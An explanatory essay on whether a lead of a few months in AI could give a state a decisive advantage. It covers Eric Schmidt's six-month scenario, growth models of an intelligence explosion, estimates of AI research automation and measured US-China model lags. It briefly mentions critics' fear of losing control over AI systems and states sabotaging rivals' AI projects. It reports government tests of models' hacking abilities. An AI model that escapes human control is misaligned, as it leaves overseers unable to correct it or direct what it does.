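# Should a decisive lead of months push states to race in AI?

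## What is the argument for racing when months matter?

In an AI race, states or companies put speed ahead of caution, and ahead of agreement with each other, to be the first to build very capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main contestants. One common argument for racing is that if AI improves fast enough, a state only six months or a year ahead of its rivals may gain a very large advantage over them, perhaps a permanent one. Some people conclude from this that states have to race, while others conclude that racing is reckless because a rival who expects to lose everything has little reason to do nothing.

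### Schmidt's six-month scenario

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made the argument with a short story at the TED conference in 2025. In Coconote's transcript of the talk, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he casts his interviewer as the "good guy" and himself as the "bad guy". Both are on the same path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The good guy is six months ahead and certain to reach it.

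Schmidt argued that even a six-month lead could be decisive because AI development works like a business with network effects, where "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything". In his scenario, a leading company has about 1,000 programmers and is on the way to creating a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and never quit. The larger workforce speeds up the company's progress, which accelerates further as superintelligence gets near. The follower is still improving more slowly, so the gap keeps growing. Speaking as the follower, Schmidt said, "I will not be able to catch you," and added that the leader would by then have the tools to destroy him.

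In his account, the follower first tries to steal the leader's code, then to plant spies, then to tamper with the leader's model to get a day ahead. If good security defeats all of that, the follower bombs the data centre. Schmidt said that serious people were already discussing preemption, and he guessed that the situation was about five years off. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he told the story again in June 2025 at a Washington technology fair that his own organisation hosts.

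This is a thought experiment, and it contains no figure for how steep the slope has to be. Schmidt's later remarks show how much the argument depends on that figure. In a May 2026 talk, transcribed as Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said that China had come within six months of the United States, after putting it one to two years behind a year earlier, and he called six months "a nanosecond". He therefore treated a six-month lead as unbridgeable in the thought experiment and as trivial in May. Both can be true if the slope is gentle today and turns steep later. By October 2026, according to an interview reported in Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he thought that a six-month gap meant the United States was already losing, because Chinese companies give their models away. That remark concerns the competition for users, in which the better model does not always win.

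### The main terms

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If a Chinese company matches today's best American model next April, the American lead today is the number of months until then.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. A single system would come close if it could draft a contract, find a bug in a program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a competent professional.

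Superintelligence lies well beyond AGI. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, described it in one of the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* as AI smarter than Einstein, with a million copies running in a data centre, much faster than a human thinks. Schmidt set a higher threshold on the podcast Moonshots (2025), describing intelligence beyond the sum of what humans can do. The threshold matters because a state could reach AGI and still be far from the level at which its lead is supposed to become decisive.

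An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. Schmidt's million AI programmers would start one if they built better AI programmers, which then built even better ones in less time.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis). A state that could disable every other state's armed forces by hacking, with little harm to itself, would have such an advantage. A state that could expect to defeat its rivals only after heavy losses would lack one and would still have to bargain with them.

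A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. Suppose the United States funds a crash programme for AGI purely as insurance against a Chinese one. Chinese leaders cannot tell that the motive is defensive, so they start their own programme, and both countries end up less secure.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the case for racing comes to six premises and a conclusion.

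1. AI capability grows very fast, at least in the period around superintelligence.
2. A lead of months is therefore a large gap in capability.
3. The leader can convert that gap into military or economic power.
4. That power lasts.
5. Rivals know this.
6. Racing improves a state's chance of being first by enough to justify what racing costs.

So states should race.

The argument also has an unlisted premise, that it would be good for this particular state to win. Mateusz treats this as a separate thesis from whether such an advantage is possible. American advocates usually defend it by warning about who might win instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, since perfectly obedient robotic police and soldiers would remove the risk of coups and revolts.

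Each premise can fail while the others hold. Growth may slow because inputs run short. Schmidt named electricity as the natural limit in 2025, but by May 2026 he thought the limit was cash, at roughly $50 billion for each gigawatt of data centre. He also doubts the most aggressive dates, and said on Moonshots that forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2026 or 2027 were probably off by a factor of one and a half to two.

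A six-month lead is a small gap in capability if capability doubles every two years and a very large one if it doubles every month. But fast growth alone does not determine the size of the gap, because a follower may catch up at any pace of growth by copying the leader's work, through theft or by training a model on a stronger model's answers.

A better model does not immediately give a state more power. People first have to use it to design, test and build weapons and industries, and in the meantime the rival keeps its army and possibly its nuclear missiles. Schmidt also does not explain why that power would last. A follower six months behind on the same curve reaches the leader's present position in six months, however steep the curve is. For the follower to stay behind for good, the leader must use those six months to hold it back, or the follower's own progress must stall.

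The claim that rivals know all this has little evidence behind it in China's case. In early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it either sought or rejected a decisive advantage through AI, and judged the party more interested in specific applications. Schmidt came to a similar view. Buntz (2025), in *‘Don’t screw it up’*, quotes him as saying that he had thought the two countries were competing as peers in AI, but had found China "very focused on taking AI and applying it to everything". The Chinese government could change its mind without announcing it.

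The argument depends most on its sixth premise, which gets the least discussion. If China matches every American acceleration, both countries reach advanced AI sooner but in the same order, with less time to make the systems safe. Mateusz adds a point that advocates tend to overlook, which is that finishing ahead of China doesn't mean being better off than under some other policy. The winner of an arms race can end up worse off than if there had been no race. Critics warn that racing could lead to loss of control over the AI systems, war between great powers, and the concentration of power in very few hands.

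The claim that states will race needs different evidence from the claim that they should. Whether they will race depends on what their leaders believe, and leaders who wrongly think that a short lead is decisive will race just as hard as leaders who are right. Whether they should race depends on what is actually true, including the downsides of racing. Racing could be a mistake even if the first five premises are all true.

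Political speech mixes predictions about a rival with conclusions about what to do. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," said the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The second sentence is a prediction about China, and the first follows from it only with the sixth premise, which he left unstated. The prediction may also help to make itself true through the security dilemma, because a state that races on the assumption that its rival will race gives the rival a reason to do so.

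### How the idea reached governments

Talk of an AI race is older than the claim that months could decide it. Mateusz points to a 2020 House Armed Services Committee report that urged the United States to win the race with China, and to 2023 Senate testimony in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that regulation could slow American industry and let China move faster. Neither made clear whether winning meant world domination or a larger market share.

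Mateusz dates the stronger version to 2024 and credits two essays with spreading it, *Situational Awareness*, published in June, and *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the second, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy.

Aschenbrenner's main military claim concerns a lead of one to three years, which he compares to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. If AI research accelerates into a fast intelligence explosion, he thinks it plausible, though no more than that, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. His argument gives readers who doubt such an explosion no reason to think a six-month lead would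 be decisive.

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Early in 2025, the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (Fortune, 2025).

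Among senior officials, Bessent has made the strongest claims about what losing the race would mean. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Washington could hold talks on AI with Beijing because the United States was ahead, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *US can hold AI talks with China*. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September, at a Breitbart News event in Washington, he said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country.

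Bloomberg's report of that event, carried by The Straits Times as *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, suggests that his remark was aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Bessent spoke of China pulling away, which suggests a wide and growing gap, but he did not say whether a lead of a few months would count as one. He asserted that the gap would turn into power without arguing that growth is fast enough for months to matter. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that in November he described a dialogue with Beijing on model testing and serious incidents that includes no commitment to slow down.

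### The main positions

People who have thought about the argument come down in roughly five places.

- Race to win: Bessent and the 2024 commission hold that the United States must stay ahead or get there first, since the cost of losing would be too great.
- Build a lead and spend it on safety: Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to be about two years ahead, so that it can "cash in" some of that time on careful work at the dangerous moments.
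- Deter: Schmidt and his co-authors Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang want each side to be able to sabotage the other's AI projects, so that neither dares to try for dominance.
- Agree to slow down: critics who expect both sides to lose if either crosses the finish line want the rivals to hold back together, whereas Schmidt told his TED audience that stopping "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work".
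- Reject the race picture: Mateusz doubts that AI will give any state a decisive advantage soon enough to justify the effort, and expects that a race without one could end in a stand-off like that of the Cold War.

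## What does fast growth do to a lead of six months?

Schmidt's scenario assumes that fast growth turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the growth curve. If capability doubles at regular intervals, a follower on the same curve stays behind by the same factor indefinitely. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, that factor grows, and two systems six months apart can eventually have little in common.

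### A lead under steady growth

Suppose capability doubles every d months and the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, L months later. The follower is then L/d doublings behind, so the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. This ratio stays constant over time as long as L and d do not change.

The best-known measure to put into the formula is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Anthropic later found doubling times of about four months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months.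 The table shows what a lead of six months (183 days) amounts to at these speeds, with a much slower and a much faster case for comparison.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 196 days | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 89 days | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

At the speeds measured so far, a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks roughly a quarter to a half as long as those the frontier model can handle. This gives the leader a real advantage, but probably not enough for a state to dictate terms to its rivals.

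The absolute gap does grow. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, then when the leader's model handles one-hour tasks, the follower's handles tasks of about 21 minutes, a difference of 39 minutes. A year later the leader has reached eight hours and the follower about two hours and 50 minutes, a difference of more than five hours. On a chart with hours on the vertical axis, the follower seems to be falling further behind, but it still needs exactly six months to reach the leader's current level.

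Schmidt's follower never catches up because the leader improves faster. That is a separate assumption from fast growth. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months and the follower's every seven. The lead then lengthens by three quarters of a month each month (7/4 − 1), so a six-month lead grows to 15 months within a year. More chips, more money or a larger workforce of AI programmers could all produce such a difference in growth rates, but fast growth alone does not. If both sides doubled twice as fast, the lead would still lengthen by three quarters of a month each month.

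A follower that can copy is better off because it has more to copy the further behind it falls. Suppose the same slow follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, every month. The leader's faster growth adds about 0.11 doublings to the gap each month, so the gap settles at about 1.1 doublings, where copying removes as much as growth adds. The capability ratio settles at 2.1 and the lead at a little over four months, even though this follower would fall further behind every month without copying. In general, the gap settles at the difference between the two growth rates divided by the share of the gap closed each month. If the follower closes only a twentieth of the gap each month, the ratio settles at 4.4 and the lead at almost nine months.

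*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think espionage would, for this reason, make any advantage short-lived. The same formula suggests that an advantage could last if the leader began to double its capability every month. If the follower's own doubling time stayed at seven months and its copying at a tenth, the ratio would level off at about 380.

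### Why the choice of scale matters

These ratios all come from a measure in minutes and hours. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on that scale recent progress looks like a nearly straight line. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or about seven points in six months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A model six months behind would score about 160, which looks like a gap of 4%.

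Neither picture is wrong. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses chess ratings to explain the problem. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Researchers have not agreed on which description is more natural, or on whether either is.

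*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also treats Epoch's index as a logarithm, and uses the index's exponential as its measure of capability. On that scale, seven points are a factor of about 1,100. The same six months can therefore be reported as 4%, a factor of two to four, or a factor of a thousand. Anyone who uses such a number to call a lead enormous or trivial should say which scale it comes from.

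The same economists also convert the seven points into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They use an estimate from Epoch's work that the index gains about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so seven points correspond to about three times as much effective compute. On this estimate, a follower could make up a six-month lag with three times the training compute, algorithms three times as efficient, or some combination of the two. That is expensive but within reach of a large state.

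If the follower's model today is as good as the leader's was six months ago, the lead is six months on any scale, whether hours, points or odds. But the number of months doesn't show how much the difference in capability matters. Seven points could matter a great deal if they include the step at which a model becomes able to break into well-defended networks, and very little if they include no comparable step.

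When time horizons are long, the ratio between a leader's and a follower's may exaggerate how far apart the two are. Ord warns that METR's measure resembles what engineers call the mean time between failures. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks instead of once in 50 has doubled its time between failures, but its success rate has risen only from 98% to 99%. A perfectly reliable model would have an infinite time horizon and might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning. METR's current tasks also take people 16 hours at most, so they cannot give reliable values for horizons longer than that.

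### A lead under accelerating growth

The argument that a lead of months could be decisive depends on growth speeding up. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, which he puts at more than five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. A six-month lead would amount to a factor of 1.8 if five orders of magnitude were spread evenly over ten years, and a factor of more than 300 if they were spread evenly over one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that expecting such explosive progress supports the belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, but they doubt that it would.

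The simplest formula for accelerating growth is 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date at which capability would become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite, but the curve may still fit part of the way there, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. He traces this type of model to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. In this model, once AI does the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

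If the follower is L months behind, the leader's capability on this curve is 1 + L/(T − t) times the follower's. For a lag of six months, this ratio is 1.25 two years before T, 2 six months before, 7 one month before and 27 one week before. The lag stays the same, but almost all of the divergence in capability comes at the end. Someone comparing the two countries' models two years before T would see a modest gap and could reasonably conclude that the race was close.

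A rising growth rate makes a fixed lead more valuable, and a singularity is only the most extreme case. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on. This curve never becomes vertical, but a follower six months behind trails by a factor of about 6 after half a year and more than 50 after a full year. Had growth stayed at 10% a month, the factor would have stayed at about 1.8.

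Ord thinks singularities are harder to reach than most economic models imply, because AI improves in steps. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start on the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so the total stays finite. A singularity would require the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord considers that very unlikely, because every self-improvement loop he can think of includes a step that takes some minimum time.

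The size of a six-month lead in capability also depends on the generation time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a frontier model can take three months or more. At that pace the leader is about two generations ahead, and if each generation doubles capability, the leader is 4 times as capable as its rival. If the generation time fell to two weeks with the same gain per generation, the leader would be 13 generations ahead and more than 8,000 times as capable. Further training of a finished model is one way to shorten the generation time, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

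Every such curve eventually flattens. Ord sketches an explosion that begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and levels off at a ceiling. That ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, a lack of training data, or the limits of intelligence itself. If capability doubles every four months at the start, a six-month lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If automation then makes progress ten times as fast for at least six months, the lead grows to 15 doublings, making the leader about 33,000 times as capable. The follower reaches the ceiling six months after the leader, and the ratio returns to 1.

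Even without any acceleration, a ceiling shrinks a lead well before either side reaches it. On an ordinary S-curve, a starting ratio of 2.8 between leader and follower falls to 1.9 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling and to 1.2 when the leader is at 90%. But Ord points out that an explosion may stall because of limits in the system that started it, so two rivals need not level off at the same height. A follower with worse chips or poorer data could stop at a lower ceiling and stay there.

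### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI that helps with AI research produces accelerating growth only if the extra research labour it supplies grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. The problems get harder because researchers pick the easy gains first, so each further improvement takes more work than the one before.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, express this as a single number, which the literature calls r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much work, and so can run twice as many AI researchers.

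To see why one is the dividing line, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is exactly one, doubling cumulative research doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, so growth stays exponential. In general, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 that factor is 0.87, so the doublings speed up. At r = 0.8 it is 1.15, so they slow down and growth is slower than exponential.

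If a follower is on the same curve as the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises roughly as the 1/(T − t) formula describes for as long as r stays above one. When r is below one, the ratio shrinks towards 1 even if the follower copies nothing, because each doubling takes the leader longer than the last.

Tadepalli argues that measuring research labour as a single quantity misses an important distinction. It would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the most gifted people in the field, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress in efficiency alone is limited by the tasks that still need people, while progress in capability alone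 spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly over more tasks. In his model, an explosion requires the return on each to exceed one, so a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other.

Both accounts deal with software and cognitive labour, but other things could limit progress, most importantly the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, or better extrapolation may make them sufficient. Tadepalli's estimates come from a model that leaves out this bottleneck.

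Acceleration could also be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result at once, but improves no faster at work that needs slow feedback from the world. A six-month lead might then be very large in programming but ordinary in biology or logistics. They also describe brief growth spurts. If training a model depends on two processes that cost the same and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, however good AI gets at that process. A lead that widened during the spurt would then stop widening unless AI also began to speed up the other process.

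### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

AI already does a large part of the work inside the companies that build it. The share of Anthropic's AI research led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's own index. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March and describe the index as the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. At first, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. By 2025–2026 they had agents that could edit entire files on their own.

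OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart of what the median researcher there spends on AI per day. Spending starts near zero in February 2026, levels off at about $150 in early summer and reaches roughly $600 by late August. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

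Figures like these show how much AI the laboratories use, but they are a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up half the time of a project, a tool that writes it instantly only doubles the pace, and further gains depend on the next bottleneck. People's own estimates of the gain vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers, who put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos Preview model. Yet Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI.

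Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such reports into a test. They estimate how much each additional point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research, and compare that with the increase needed for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return to research of one. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is around 9%. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

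This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own speed. The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that vary widely. In one estimate the economists list, efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which reverses the conclusion. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

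The 9% figure matters for a six-month lead even if no explosion follows. Over seven points it compounds to a factor of about 1.8, so the leader's AI would make its researchers nearly twice as productive as the follower's. This gives Schmidt's steeper slope some basis in present conditions, but only if the follower has to rely on its own models. The leader also loses part of its advantage to harder problems, because it has already used the easier ideas still open to the follower.

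Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect an explosion. They agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on an earlier version of the same economic paper, so it is not a second finding. They also cite estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The calculation depends on demanding conditions, and nobody has observed research under full automation.

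The newest estimate, which Tadepalli published on 27 October 2026, falls almost on the dividing line. He puts the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. But with a binding return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5% in the long run. An explosion in his mathematical sense could therefore begin so gently that a state with a lead of a few months would stay ahead by only a small factor for a long time.

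In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion. His mathematics also limits what any of these calibrations can prove, because whether growth runs away depends on returns across the whole range of capability, including levels that no system has reached. A return above one today is evidence for an explosion and a return below one is evidence against it, but returns can later improve or worsen. He recommends watching the trend in returns and asking laboratories to report how long each generation of models takes.

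Political leaders are thus hearing confident statements about a quantity that specialists cannot say is above or below one. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI's scaling laws predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities with computing power, and that another year or two of this would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even if he is right about the exponential, steady growth of that kind keeps a follower on the same curve a constant factor behind. A lead of months can become decisive through growth alone only if the growth rate itself rises.

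Knowing how fast algorithms become more efficient would do more than anything else to settle this. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when that rate is in the slowest fifth of its plausible range, and occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Better estimates would require knowing how much compute went into recent frontier models, and outsiders have only uncertain estimates of this for models since 2024.

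## How long are leads today, and how do followers catch up?

Six months is close to the middle of recent estimates of the American lead over China. The estimates published in 2026 range from about three months to nine, partly because some compare Chinese models with American ones and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out.

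### The measured lags

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed by less. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that they were three months behind the best closed models on average, and in May 2026 that they had lagged by an average of four months since January.

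Two government institutes run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and hacking, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, found that these two Chinese models performed like closed models four to seven months older.

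Most press and political estimates put the lead at about six months or more. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint (2026), that they trail by months or more.

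Figures from the autumn of 2026 are a little higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

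Other estimates use percentages, which make the gap look almost closed. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

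Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave the voting unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%.

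### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, so its results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
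| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking tests, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| All subjects, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. In its simulations, a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on a company network. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 fell further behind on the simulations, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

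Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data by accident. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some that it had never published. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models* similarly estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may exist only because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform worse.

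The size of the American lead over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depends on the test. In July 2026, K3 beat leading American models at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 behind at hacking. On 41 tasks that involved attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire estimates from this result that the lag in hacking is about six months.

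The measured lag also depends on how people count months. yaroslavvb looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the follower. Suppose leading models scored 150 in August and 154 in November, and a follower scores 151 the next March. The November model is the first to match or beat the follower, so the lag is four months, even though the follower's score is much closer to the August model's. This may help explain why Epoch reports a four-month lag for early 2026 but also an eight-point gap, which is more than six months of progress at the index's usual pace.

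A lag is also shortest on the day the follower releases a new model, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. The scores themselves are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which equals about nine months of progress at the frontier. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, but the lag for any one model is still a rough figure.

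Most of these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. But a company can use a new model in its own research before any outsider sees it, or give it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The measured lead is still right if American and Chinese companies hold their models back for equally long, but if American companies hold theirs back three months longer, the true lead is three months longer than measured.

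### Leads between firms

Leads between American companies are much shorter. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes were too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook it three weeks later with 153.7, though the uncertainty range around each score was about ten points wide.

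This turnover is evidence against Schmidt's scenario, at least so far. The leading companies already use their own models to speed up research. If a small lead compounded, one company should hold first place for longer and longer, and none has done so with its released models. But these companies have similar chips and plenty of money, and they recruit from the same pool of researchers, so their rivalry is weak evidence about how a follower with far fewer resources would fare.

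### How followers catch up

A follower that knows which ideas succeeded can avoid many failed experiments, and published papers and open-weight models supply some of the details. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

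Followers also train comparable models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. The two models' scores differ by less than two points. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and if Moonshot copied answers from a rival's model, its total would exclude the compute the rival used to build that model.

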